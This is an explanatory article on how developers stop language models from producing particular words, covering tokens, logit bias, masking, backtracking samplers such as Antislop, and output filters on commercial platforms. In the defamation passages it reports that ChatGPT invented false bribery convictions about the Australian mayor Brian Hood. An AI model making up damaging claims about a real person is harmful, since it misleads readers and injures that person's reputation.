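# Stopping a language model from using particular words: filters, training and paraphrase

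## Words, tokens and the places where a rule can act

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text will continue, and a chatbot is such a program with a user's message as the text so far. People who build, sell, regulate or use these systems often want them never to produce certain words or phrases, such as a slur, a person's name, the name of a banned organisation or a cliché. A word-level rule forbids particular words or phrases, whatever they mean in context, and the list of them is called a blocklist. Such rules appeal to people partly because they are simple. Anyone can read a blocklist and check a text against it, which they can't do with a rule against being hurtful or dull.

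Language models do not produce text word by word, which affects how well such a rule works on them.

### How a model writes

A model reads and writes tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. For English, OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rough average of four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token. The token vocabulary is fixed before the model's training begins, usually by byte-pair encoding, an algorithm that starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the pairs that occur together most often in a large body of text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) gives a typical vocabulary size of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Common words become single tokens, and rare words are split into several. Words in other languages tend to be split into more tokens than English words because so much of the training text is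 English. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in the twelve German words of an Einstein title.

A word's token can also change with spaces and capitals. Most vocabularies attach a space to the word after it, and *red* at the start of a line, *red* after a space and *Red* can be three unrelated tokens. With lower case, initial capital and full capitals, each with and without the space, one word can have six forms. Land and Meister (2026), in *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies*, examined cl100k, a vocabulary that OpenAI released in 2022. Of the 10,000 most frequent English words, it stores 3,784 whole, in 4.2 forms each on average, and 771 of them in all six. For banning words, it matters more that 5,178 words in cl100k are a single token with the space and two or more without it, or the reverse. *Together* may be one token after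 a space, and *to* plus *gether* without it. A rule against a word therefore has to cover several unrelated token sequences. In its guide to banning tokens, OpenAI stops a model from completing "Once upon a" with "time" by listing two token numbers, one for the word with a leading space and one without.

At each step the model computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

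$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to one. Suppose the text so far is "Simmer the beans in a large", and suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that the vocabulary holds only three tokens, with invented logits:

| Candidate token | Logit | Exponential of the logit | Probability |
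|---|---|---|---|
| pot | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| saucepan | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| bowl | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The exponentials add up to 11.11, and each token's probability is its exponential divided by that total. The system then draws one token at random in these proportions, so *pot* comes up in about two draws out of three and *bowl* in about one out of eleven. The system adds the token to the text, and the model scores the whole vocabulary again with the longer text as context. This repeats until the system draws a token that marks the end. The scores can change a lot from one step to the next. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, *the* has a probability of 0.33 after "So long and thanks for" and 0.77 after "So long and thanks for all".

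Because the probabilities always add up to one, any probability a rule takes away from *pot* goes to the other candidates, and the most likely of those is often a synonym. Sampling can also pick improbable words. A word with one chance in a thousand at each of a thousand positions has a 63% chance of appearing at least once. Developers can make unlikely words rarer by dividing every logit by a number below one, called the temperature, before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, *pot* rises to 0.87 in the example and *bowl* falls below 0.02. Developers could also take the most likely token every time, but the resulting text is generic and often repetitive, according to *Large Language Models*, a chapter of the same textbook. Most systems therefore keep some randomness, and anyone designing a rule has to account for it.

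### Where a rule can act

The logits depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Jurafsky and Martin describe training in four stages. Pretraining has the model predict the next token across billions of tokens, mostly from the web. Instruction tuning then trains it on examples of instructions and suitable responses. Preference training uses pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred kind more probable. The last stage rewards correct answers to problems whose solutions a program can check. Fine-tuning means any further training of an existing model. It changes the weights and so affects every later conversation, while a prompt changes only the context.

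A word-level rule can enter this process at five points:

- Developers can remove texts containing the word from the training data.
- They can alter the training objective, so that outputs containing the word earn a lower score.
- They can put the prohibition into the instructions, usually in the system prompt, a text that the operator silently places before the user's own.
- They can interfere with token choice, lowering or cancelling the word's logits before each draw.
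- They can leave generation as it is and pass the finished text through an output filter, a separate program that withholds, replaces or cuts off whatever matches the blocklist.

OpenAI acted at three of the five places to curb one well-documented word habit. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the habit to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the personality's reward signal tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers without them. The habit then spread to conversations where nobody had chosen that personality. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and when staff saw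 the habit again in Codex, the company's coding tool, they used an instruction instead. A developer can change data and rewards only before or during training, but can add an instruction at any time.

In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to produce certain names, including David Mayer, Jonathan Turley and Brian Hood. A press report in the AI Incident Database attributes this to a hard-coded filter that blocks the output before it reaches the user. Willison (2024) pointed out that OpenAI's programming interface, through which other companies use its models, was unaffected. That fits a filter in the consumer app but would be odd if the names had been trained out of the model itself.

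### What a rule can aim at

The narrowest target is an exact string, a fixed sequence of characters. The ChatGPT filter seems to have targeted one. IFLScience found that the chatbot would repeat "David Meyer" but gave an error for "David Mayer". 404 Media got the same error when it asked the chatbot to read "reyam divad" from right to left, presumably because the answer would have contained the forbidden string.

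A rule may instead cover a word and its inflections, such as *run*, *runs*, *ran* and *running*. A plain search for the letters of *run* finds *running* but misses *ran*, and it also matches *prune* and *trunk*. Stemmers, which strip endings, and lemmatisers, which return a form to its dictionary entry, do better. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) used both tools when they had language models play Taboo in Italian. In this party game, a player gets others to guess a target word without using five forbidden words printed on the card. Using a related form of a forbidden word also breaks the rules, so the researchers counted verbatim uses and related forms separately.

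Concepts, unlike words, have no fixed spelling. Jurafsky and Martin give a sentence that refers to Victoria Chen by name and as "CFO of Megabucks Banking", "her" and "the 38-year-old", so a blocklist with her name on it would catch one mention in four. Many people can also share a name, and 404 Media could not tell which David Mayer the ChatGPT filter was supposed to protect. A rule can cover a concept directly. The system prompt of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which *Large Language Models* quotes, excludes information that could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, without listing forbidden words. But applying such a rule takes some grasp of meaning, which a string search lacks.

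Finally, there is the effect on readers: offence, a damaged reputation, a new ability to do harm, or irritation. The effect depends on who is reading and what else they have read. OpenAI concedes that a single "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless, even charming. The annoyance came from meeting goblins repeatedly, a problem nobody could have found by inspecting answers one at a time.

Word-level rules act on strings and on words with their inflections, but their purposes usually concern concepts or effects. The Codex instruction, which Willison (2026) reproduced, involves both words and concepts. It lists goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons by name, extends the ban to all other animals and creatures, and lifts it wherever the creature is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. A string filter could enforce the list of names but could not apply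 the exception, which requires judging relevance.

### What people want from word rules

Six purposes account for most word-level rules, and the distance between the blocklist and the purpose varies among them.

| Purpose | What a blocklist can hold | What the purpose concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | Slurs and obscenities | Insult and hostility towards people |
| Private or defamed persons | Names, phone numbers, email addresses | Exposure of a person, or false claims about one |
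| Copied text | Distinctive passages from a protected work | The author's rights in the work |
| Political censorship | Names of leaders, movements and events | What citizens can learn and discuss |
| Dangerous knowledge | Names of substances and techniques | A reader's ability to cause harm |
| Style | Overused words and phrases | Prose that readers find stale or artificial |

With copied text and style, the problem is almost the string itself. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) compared creative writing by Google's Gemma 3 12B with human text and found the name "Elara" 85,513 times as frequent in the model's stories. A reader tired of "Elara" objects to that particular word. Defamation complaints, by contrast, are about false claims. In 2023, as Willison recalled, ChatGPT invented lurid claims about Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, who settled with OpenAI out of court. A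 filter on his name stops those claims, but it also blocks every true statement that uses the name and every mention of anyone else called Brian Hood.

### Four measures of success

Counting forbidden words is not enough to evaluate a rule, because a model that produced no text would get a perfect score. A fair evaluation measures how often the word still appears, how often the rule blocks harmless text, how the rule affects quality and speed, and whether it meets its purpose.

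For the first of these, Paech and colleagues use the suppression rate, the percentage by which a method reduces the frequency of forbidden words compared with the unmodified model's output. If a word falls from 200 occurrences per million words to 20, the rate is 90%. Because the rate is relative, a high figure can still leave a word heavily overused. A cut of 90% would leave "Elara" some 8,500 times as frequent as in human writing. Candussio and colleagues instead report the share of whole descriptions that comply with the rules of the game, so a single violation makes the whole description count as a failure. Both measures need the unmodified model as a baseline, because models differ in how readily they use the forbidden words without intervention. When the prompt did not mention the forbidden words, between 24.7% and 34.0% of the Taboo descriptions still complied, depending on the model.

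Harmless text that a rule blocks is harder to count, because someone has to read it and judge it. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's training data for creature words, it classed "raccoon" and "pigeon" with "goblin" as verbal tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A ban on all animal words would have blocked those uses too. Jurafsky and Martin report that software that scores text for toxicity often flags harmless writing in minority dialects such as African American English, so the false alarms fall mainly on particular groups of people.

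Quality needs several measures, because a method can remove a word cleanly and cause damage elsewhere. Paech and colleagues had GPT-5 grade the writing for coherence, repetition and formatting, computed an index of lexical diversity set to 100 for the unmodified model, and ran standard tests of school mathematics and general knowledge. The grades deserve some caution because they reflect another language model's preferences. Speed is simpler to measure, as the number of tokens the system delivers per second with and without the rule.

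Whether a rule meets its purpose is the most important of these questions and the one least likely to have a ready-made measure. The Taboo study shows a workable way to create one. The researchers showed each description, without the card, to a second language model and recorded the probability it gave to the first token of the target word. They also ran a separate guessing study with eight people. A high score is a success in Taboo because the guesser has understood the idea without the forbidden words, but it would be a failure for a censor who had banned those words to suppress the idea.

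## Blocking words while the text is being generated

The program that picks each token during generation can block a word by never picking the forbidden token. This needs no retraining and doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. But the program works with tokens, whereas people write their rules in words and phrases, and this mismatch causes most of the problems with these methods.

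### Logit bias and masking

The simplest method adds a fixed number, a logit bias, to a token's logit before the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If $b_i$ is the bias on token $i$, then

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i + b_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + b_j}}$$

A negative bias makes a token rarer and a positive one makes it more common. In the earlier sentence about simmering beans, *pot* had a logit of 2, *saucepan* 1 and *bowl* 0. A bias on *pot* alone changes the probabilities as follows:

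| Bias on *pot* | pot | saucepan | bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| −1 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| −5 | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| −100 | practically 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

Each −1 of bias divides the odds of *pot* against the other candidates by about 2.7, so a bias of −5 divides them by 148. A bias of −100 reduces the probability of *pot* to around $7 \times 10^{-44}$. Masking sets the logit to minus infinity, which makes the probability exactly zero. With either method, the remaining candidates keep their proportions, here 2.7 to 1 in favour of *saucepan*.

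In the *time* example from OpenAI's guide, a bias of −100 on both tokens makes GPT-3.5 Turbo complete "Once upon a" with "midnight dreary", as in the opening line of Edgar Allan Poe's *The Raven*. Another example in the guide bans *pot* from recipes by listing only one token number, so the model can still use any form of the word that has a different number in the vocabulary.

A moderate negative bias works as a soft ban, so the word can still appear when nothing else fits. Finding the right size takes trial and error. OpenAI settled on a bias of 5 to get *microwave* into its recipes, because 1 often had no effect and 10 produced the word too often. A fixed bias also has a different effect at each step, because the gap between the word's score and the scores of the alternatives changes. A bias of −5 nearly removes *pot* from the sentence about beans. In a sentence where *pot* scored 12 higher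 than the only alternative, the same bias would still leave it with a 99.9% chance of being chosen.

### Which services still offer logit bias

Anyone who runs a model on their own computers can change its logits. Customers of a commercial service can do so only if the provider's API has a setting for it, which some large providers offer and others don't.

OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference for its chat interface, still lists the setting, called logit_bias, with values from −100 to 100. OpenAI cautions there that support varies by model, particularly for newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. It recommends trying a different interface, Responses, for new projects. In July 2025 Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure, listed logit_bias among the settings that reasoning models do not support, but its general reference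 still documented the setting in May 2026. Weights & Biases, which hosts models for developers, includes logit_bias in its request format, though the models it hosts may not all obey it. xAI's *Inference API*, the reference for the Grok models, marks the setting as unsupported.

Anthropic's compatibility layer lets programs written for OpenAI's interface send requests to Claude. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the layer ignores logit_bias and drops most unsupported settings without an error message. A developer who moves an application from OpenAI to Claude this way can therefore lose a word ban without noticing. Even when a provider accepts logit_bias, it may work only under certain conditions. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one programmer reported that biases took effect on a GPT-5 chat model only at a temperature of 0 or 1 and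 with another sampling setting at its default. Developers can be sure a ban works only if they test it on the exact model and settings they use.

Providers also retire models. OpenAI has announced that it will shut down GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model used in its guide's example, on 23 October 2026. Token numbers are specific to a vocabulary, so when the developer switches to a newer model, a blocklist of numbers may block the wrong words or nothing.

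### Why token bans misfire

Paech and colleagues point out that if a vocabulary splits *catatonic* into *cat* and *atonic*, blocking the word by banning its first token also blocks every other word that begins with that token, including *cat* itself. The first tokens of rare words are often short, common fragments, so banning one rare word this way can block many ordinary ones.

A model can also build a banned word from tokens other than the usual ones. The vocabulary contains short fragments and single letters that can form any word, so *time* could come out as *t* plus *ime*. Models seldom do this, because a given word is nearly always split the same way in their training text, but a ban makes it more likely. Suppose the usual token has a probability of 0.95 and a fragment that could also begin the word has 0.001. Once the system masks the usual token, the fragment's probability rises twentyfold,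 to 0.02. This may be one reason why OpenAI says only that a bias of −100 will block a token "in most cases". Paech and colleagues cite a comparison of banning methods in machine translation by Jon and colleagues (2023), in which models produced slightly different spellings or closely related forms of the banned words.

Banning a single character largely avoids both problems. A character normally sits inside one token, so masking every token that contains it bans it completely. Roush and colleagues used this kind of filtering in 2022 to make models write without the letter *e*.

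The list of tokens can still be long. In October 2025, Samuel Paech, *Antislop*'s first author, posted *squash the em-dash*, a small program to stop a version of GPT-4o from using the em dash, the long dash that many readers associate with chatbots. Its blocklist has 54 entries. Forty contain the em dash: alone, in rows of up to sixteen, next to a space or a line break, or after a full stop, comma, bracket or quotation mark. In 23 of the forty, the dash forms one token with the word that follows it, such as *and*, *which* or *including*. The other 14 entries cover two similar characters, the en dash and the horizontal bar, which the model might otherwise produce instead.

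Banning the en dash also prevents its use in ranges such as 1914–18. Hyphens are still allowed, so the model can replace a dash with a hyphen between two spaces. The program generates only one test sentence, which is too little to show how well the list works. The model it uses is no longer available, as OpenAI scheduled it for shutdown in February 2026.

For whole words, Candussio and colleagues tried to block in advance every way a model could produce them. Before the model wrote its Taboo description, their program reduced each forbidden word to its stem. It then masked every token that matched the beginning of a stem, so that the model couldn't start spelling the word from fragments, and every token that began with a stem, to catch inflected forms.

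On one card, the target was *accipicchia*, an Italian exclamation of surprise, and the forbidden expressions included another exclamation, *per la miseria*. The program treated *per* ("for") and *la* ("the") as separate forbidden words and masked 2,171 tokens, including *larghezza* ("width") and a token for the English word *permitting*. The masked tokens were less than 1% of the model's 262,145, but they included two of the most common words in Italian.

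The mask blocked an average of 469 tokens per card, and no description written under it contained a forbidden word or a related form. However, 6.35% of the descriptions written under constraints on generation drifted into another language, most often English, French or Spanish, while models that had only received an instruction kept to Italian. Part of this drift is probably because a mask built from Italian stems leaves most foreign equivalents available.

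### From single tokens to phrases

Token bans suit phrases even less. Banning "voice barely above a whisper" this way would also stop the model from using *voice*, *barely*, *above* and *whisper* anywhere else. Paech and colleagues compared fiction by 67 language models with human writing and found that this phrase, with its function words removed, was among the 40 most overused three-word combinations for 68.7% of the models. A useful ban has to allow each word and block only the combination.

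Some commercial interfaces offer a crude way to block a word, which is to set it as a stop sequence, a string that ends generation. OpenAI accepts up to four stop sequences per request, though not for some of its reasoning models. Anthropic's compatibility layer also accepts them. The returned text omits the forbidden string but may break off mid-sentence.

Another option is to mask the last token of a phrase whenever the earlier ones have just appeared. The ban then takes effect only after the model has written an opening that leads naturally to the forbidden ending. After "voice barely above a", the system would block *whisper*, and the model might write *murmur* instead, which satisfies the rule but keeps most of the cliché. The result can be worse with *catatonic*, because the model has already written *cat* when *atonic* is blocked, and it must continue some other way, perhaps with an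 invented word or a sentence about a cat.

Researchers in machine translation avoided this problem with beam search, which keeps several partial texts at once. At each step, the program extends all of them, multiplies together the probabilities of the words in each, and keeps the few most probable texts, called the beam. To enforce a ban, it deletes any text that has just completed a forbidden phrase.

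Suppose the beam holds two texts, "in a large" with a probability of 0.6 and "in a heavy" with 0.4, and the rule forbids "large pot". *Pot* has a probability of 0.67 after *large* and 0.70 after *heavy*, and *saucepan* has 0.24 after *large*. The program multiplies each text's probability by that of its next word and gets 0.40 for "large pot", 0.28 for "heavy pot" and 0.14 for "large saucepan". It deletes "large pot" and continues with the other two. The program can still use *pot*, and it already has alternatives whose earlier words fit what follows.

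Comparing every partial text with every phrase on a long blocklist would be slow. Efficient versions, such as one by Hu and colleagues (2019), store the phrases in a trie, a tree in which phrases with the same beginning share a branch. The program moves along the tree as the text grows, so it doesn't need to search the whole list again.

Beam search has since become less common in open-ended writing. Because it looks for the most probable text overall, it tends to produce bland, repetitive prose, as Holtzman and colleagues showed in 2020. Paech and colleagues describe how developers have turned to random sampling for more variety. Sampling usually keeps only one text, so a program has to go back and rewrite part of it to remove a phrase.

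### Backtracking

In backtracking, the model writes freely until a forbidden expression appears. The program running it then returns to the start of that expression and has the model choose again. ExLlama, one such program, offers a hard ban on strings that works in much the same way.

Candussio and colleagues used backtracking as an alternative to their advance mask. Each time the model completed a word, their program compared the word's stem with the forbidden stems. If they matched, it deleted the word, masked the word's first token at that one position and let the model continue. They report that *per* and *la* stayed available on the *accipicchia* card. The method still blocks slightly too much. If the program deletes *catatonic*, the model can't write *cat* at that position either, though it can elsewhere in the text.

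Descriptions written with this gentler method worked only about as well as those written with the mask. When Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, both wrote the descriptions and guessed, the target's first token was among its ten most likely guesses for 17.0% of descriptions with backtracking and 17.5% with the mask. For the other combinations of writer and guesser, the two methods differed by about one percentage point at most. The backtracked descriptions averaged only 19 words, perhaps too few for the missing tokens to matter often.

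Backtracking also let a few violations through. When OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b reasoned before answering, it used a forbidden word verbatim in 1% of its descriptions, or about two of 194. So a broad mask may be good enough for a text of one or two sentences.

Zhang and colleagues (2025) also used backtracking, but without a list of banned words. They trained a model to produce a reset marker when its text turned unsafe, and the system then retries the sentence. Such a model can respond to meaning, but it may miss a string that a simple search would have found.

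### How the Antislop sampler works

The Antislop sampler (Paech and colleagues, October 2025) uses backtracking to enforce blocklists with thousands of entries. It is named after "slop", slang for the stale phrasing of machine-written text. The blocklist entries, called patterns, can be words, phrases or regular expressions. A regular expression describes a set of strings, such as all sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y".

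When matching words and phrases, the sampler ignores capitalization and requires a space or punctuation mark on either side. An entry for *cat* therefore doesn't match *cation*, but it doesn't match *cats* either, so the blocklist needs a separate entry for each inflected form. When matching word combinations, the sampler can ignore function words, so the entry "voice barely whisper" also matches "voice barely above a whisper".

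The procedure runs as follows:

1. The model generates text as usual, and the sampler stores each token together with the probabilities of the candidates at that position.
2. The sampler searches the text for forbidden patterns after each token, or, in the version for hosted models, after each short chunk of text.
3. When it finds one, it goes back to the token with which the pattern began and discards everything from there on.
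4. It lowers the stored probability of that token by an amount that the user has chosen.
5. It discards weak candidates with a filter called min-p, which keeps only tokens whose probability reaches a set fraction of the leading candidate's, and draws again from the rest.
6. If the same token comes up once more, the sampler accepts it and ignores this violation from then on. Otherwise it could go back to the same place forever.

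The formula for the fourth step is

$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \times 10^{-10s}$$

where $s$ is the ban strength, a number from 0 to 1. Each increase of 0.1 divides the probability by ten. At $s = 0$ the token keeps its original probability, and at $s = 1$ the sampler divides it by ten billion, which makes the ban effectively hard.

Paech and colleagues describe a case where a hard ban would be a mistake. The word *tapestry* is on the blocklist, the ban strength is 0.2, and min-p excludes any token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability. A user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and the model begins with "The art of Tapestry". The sampler detects the blocklisted word and goes back to that position, where *Tapestry* had a probability of 0.99 and the runner-up, *Mural*, had 0.0005. It multiplies 0.99 by $10^{-2}$, which gives 0.0099.

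*Tapestry*, the forbidden word, has lost 99% of its probability but is still by far the most likely candidate. *Mural* has only about 5% of *tapestry*'s new probability, and min-p requires 10%, so it discards *mural*. *Tapestry* is then the only candidate left, and the essay can stay on its subject. A fixed logit bias could also allow the word here, but the system would then draw from all the remaining candidates, including poor ones, unless the developer added a filter like min-p.

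The same numbers can show what other ban strengths would do. Counting only these two candidates, the formula gives:

| Ban strength | New probability of *Tapestry* | Result of the new draw |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | *Tapestry* |
| 0.2 | 0.0099 | *Tapestry* |
| 0.4 | 0.000099 | *Mural* in about five draws out of six |
| 1 | about $10^{-10}$ | *Mural* |

*Mural* first passes the filter at a strength of about 0.23. Above that, the essay on tapestries may well turn into one on murals. The best setting therefore depends on why the word is on the list. A publisher tired of *tapestry* as a metaphor would want the word allowed in an essay on weaving, but a company that has banned a slur would probably prefer an awkward sentence to one containing the slur.

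A hard ban also depends on an option that controls what the sampler does when every alternative fails its filters. With the option on, the sampler loosens the filters one after another until it finds a replacement or runs out of candidates. The configuration that Paech and colleagues published for a list of 2,000 patterns has the option off, and they note that some forbidden text then remains.

Regular expressions extend the method to recurring sentence structures, which a list of words can't describe. On Qwen3 4B, a small open-weight model that overused "not X, but Y" constructions, the sampler reduced the number of matches to zero. Legitimate sentences can have the same form, so these expressions need to be written carefully. One expression lists more than thirty words that cancel a match when they appear at a certain point.

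### What the tests found

The main comparison between the sampler and token banning used Gemma 3 12B and blocklists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 patterns. Software compiled the lists from the expressions that the model overused most relative to human writers. The shortest list was configured to contain 1,000 single words, 500 two-word combinations and 500 three-word combinations. The model answered 1,000 creative-writing prompts with each combination of method and list. GPT-5 graded each text, and the unmodified model scored 67.8 out of 100.

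At full ban strength, the sampler removed all the forbidden patterns, and its texts scored higher than those of the unmodified model. Token banning, with a bias of −100, fell to a score of 28 at 8,000 patterns, and Paech and colleagues already considered it unusable at 2,000. Its texts were incoherent and severely repetitive, with errors in spelling and grammar. A smaller test with 96 prompts from another collection gave similar results, though with wider margins of error.

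The experiment's choice of lists puts token banning at a large disadvantage. The lists contain thousands of mostly ordinary words and phrases, and because a token ban blocks the first token of each, it removes much of everyday vocabulary. The experiment doesn't measure how much banning only dashes or a dozen slurs would reduce quality.

Token banning lowered the quality score from 68 to 28 and produced broken spelling and incoherent sentences. That drop is too large to be explained by GPT-5's bias as a judge. The sampler's improvement over the unmodified model is less certain because GPT-5, rather than people, judged the quality. Paech and colleagues call for human raters to repeat the measurements.

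They also tested whether the model could still use a forbidden phrase when asked to. The prompt asked for a 500-word story that used a given blocklist phrase exactly three times. At a ban strength of 0.4, the sampler suppressed about 90% of the patterns in ordinary writing but fully allowed the phrase when the prompt required it. In the *tapestry* example, a strength of 0.4 would usually have replaced the word. When the prompt explicitly requires a phrase, the alternatives are presumably even less likely than *Mural* was in that example.

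Once some expressions are banned, the model can start to overuse others. The researchers' software therefore has the model write a second set of texts with the ban in force, checks them for newly overused expressions, and can add these to the list.

### The cost in speed

Adding a bias to some logits takes almost no time, but backtracking is slower because it discards text the model has already produced. With a long blocklist, this can happen hundreds of times in one piece of writing. Paech and colleagues measured the speed on one Nvidia H100 graphics processor, running as many requests in parallel as suited each method. With 1,000 patterns, the number of tokens delivered per second fell by 69%, so the same amount of text would take about three times as long. With 8,000 patterns, it fell by 96%, so the text would take about 25 times as long.

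The researchers call these worst-case figures, since few users need thousands of entries. Part of the loss comes from their implementation for hosted models, which generates text in chunks and searches each chunk only once it is complete. If a forbidden phrase appears near the start of a chunk, the rest of that chunk is wasted. The researchers expect a version built into the software that runs the model to be faster.

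The slowdown depends more on how often the model uses the forbidden expressions than on the length of the list. A list of overused phrases slows generation a lot because the model uses them constantly. With a list of slurs that a chatbot hardly ever produces, the sampler would seldom have to go back, and most of the extra work would be searching the text. For lists of overused phrases, Paech and colleagues developed a way to train the model on the sampler's corrections, so that it can write at its normal speed.

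Backtracking also requires access to the model's probabilities. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has this access, but the version of the sampler for hosted models needs an interface that returns the most likely tokens at each position with their probabilities. Anthropic's compatibility layer ignores requests for these and logit_bias. A company that uses Claude through this layer therefore can't use token bans or the Antislop sampler, and has to rely on stop sequences, instructions or a check of the finished text.

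## Checking the text after the model has written it

An output filter needs only the model's text, not its probabilities or vocabulary, so a company can use one with any model, even if the provider offers no logit bias. Because the filter compares characters rather than tokens, it finds *time* whether the model wrote the word as one token or as *t* plus *ime*.

### How a filter reaches a decision

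A typical filter works in three steps:

1. It normalises the text, which means reducing different ways of writing a word to a single form. It changes capitals to lower case, strips accents from letters and removes spaces and invisible characters from inside words, so that *GOBLIN*, *góblin* and *g o b l i n* all become *goblin*.
2. It searches the normalised text for every entry on the blocklist. An entry may be a fixed string or a regular expression.
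3. If it finds a match, it withholds the whole answer, replaces the matching word, has the model write a new answer, or cuts the text off at that point.

Normalising the text defeats simple disguises, but it also removes differences that matter. Spanish *año* means "year", and without its tilde it becomes *ano*, "anus". A filter that deletes every space to catch *a s s* will also find that word in "as soon as".

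The choice of action determines what the reader loses. Withholding the answer removes all the harmless text along with the word. Replacing the word keeps the rest, and readers can often guess what is missing. TrueFoundry's *Word Filtering*, the documentation for a gateway through which companies send requests to language models, gives "[FILTERED]" as the default replacement. If the filter replaced a mayor's surname this way in a false story about bribery, the story would still include his first name and office. Having the model try again produces a complete text, but it may take many attempts to get one that passes. Cutting the text off, as a stop sequence does, can leave half a sentence.

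### Innocent words that match

A plain search for *ass* also finds *classic*, *embassy* and *assessment*, and a filter that replaces *ass* with *butt* turns *classic* into *clbuttic*. Programmers call this the Scunthorpe problem, after a town in northern England whose name contains an obscenity in its second to fifth letters.

Filters usually avoid blocking names like Scunthorpe by matching only whole words, which is the default in TrueFoundry's filter. As in the Antislop sampler, this misses any inflected form that isn't on the list. It also relies on spaces between words, which some languages don't use. In Chinese, a 24-port network switch is 24口交换机. The character for "port" and the first character of "switch" together spell 口交, "oral sex", so a plain search for that term blocks an ordinary product description. To avoid this, the filter needs another program to find the word boundaries,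 and such programs also make mistakes.

Matching whole words doesn't stop a filter from blocking harmless uses of a listed word. A poultry farmer may ask about cocks, and a historian may quote a slur. These false alarms can easily outnumber the real violations, because most text is harmless. Suppose a chatbot writes a million answers a day, ten of them use a certain slur as an insult, and the filter catches all ten. If it also blocks one in 10,000 harmless answers, it blocks about 100 of them, so ten out of every eleven blocked answers are harmless.

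### Filtering text that is already on the screen

Chatbots usually stream their answers, displaying the text while the model is still writing it. A filter that waits for the finished text makes streaming impossible. At 50 tokens per second, a 500-token answer takes ten seconds to write, and the user would see none of it until then.

If the forbidden phrases are fixed, a filter can avoid most of that wait by holding back only the words at the end of the text that might begin one of them. If the list contains "large pot" and the model has written "Simmer the beans in a large", the filter releases everything up to *a* and keeps *large*. It releases both words if the next one is *saucepan* and stops if it is *pot*. When no phrase is longer than three words, the filter never holds back more than about three words, or four tokens, which is a delay of less than a tenth of a second at the same speed.

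Other rules can't be checked until the model has written much more text. A regular expression for "It's not X, it's Y" may match only at the end of a long sentence, and a program that judges whether a paragraph is defamatory needs the whole paragraph. If the operator delays the text only briefly, the user may already have read the first half of an answer by the time the check rejects it. The operator therefore has to choose between making everyone wait and sometimes deleting text in front of the user. Users notice deletions and may already have read or copied the text, and the operator can't recall text that has gone through an API to another company's program.

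### What the cloud providers' filters match

Amazon Bedrock, the service through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out models from several developers, has a set of filters called Guardrails. According to AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*, the operator can switch on a list of profanities that AWS maintains and can also create a custom list of up to 10,000 entries, each no longer than three words. For the custom list, AWS suggests offensive terms and the names of competitors and products.

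Both lists can apply to users' prompts, the model's responses or both. When the filter finds a match, it either blocks the text and shows a message the operator wrote, or lets the text through and only reports the match. The second setting lets operators count false matches before they start blocking anything.

AWS calls the matching "exact match". Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · AI Practitioner*, a set of study notes for an AWS examination, explains that this means matching whole words regardless of capitalization. Many clichés exceed the three-word limit. "Voice barely above a whisper" has five words, so an operator would have to enter a fragment such as "above a whisper", which would block other sentences too.

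Microsoft's filter for the OpenAI models on its Azure cloud is more flexible. According to Microsoft's *Use a blocklist in Azure OpenAI*, an entry can be an exact match or a regular expression, with up to 1,000 characters in either case. In the usual notation, `\bgoblins?\b` matches *goblin* and *goblins* as whole words but not *hobgoblin*. In its instructions for Azure AI Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, Microsoft describes blocklists as a preview feature available only for Azure OpenAI models.

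Both companies offer these lists alongside filters that respond to meaning. Microsoft's *Content filtering* explains that Azure uses neural networks to sort text into four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and four levels of severity. With AWS's Guardrails, a bank can describe a forbidden topic, such as illegal investment advice, and the filter looks for that topic without a list of trigger words. These filters can catch a paraphrase, but their decisions are harder to predict than those of a word list. Barking Iguana warns that a stricter setting on the AWS content filters removes more harmless text along with the harmful.

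### The names that stopped ChatGPT

The filter behind ChatGPT's trouble with certain names probably dates from 2023. That spring, members of the public told Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, that ChatGPT had listed him among people found guilty in a bribery case involving Note Printing Australia, a company owned by the country's central bank. Hood had worked there, but his lawyers said he had reported the bribes and was never charged (Fortune, 2023).

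Hood gave OpenAI 28 days to act. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reports that the dispute ended in April 2023, when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. By mid-2023, the magazine's reporters had found that ChatGPT stopped its reply when it reached Hood's name. A reader of the technology blog Techdirt had noticed the same thing about a month after Hood threatened to sue.

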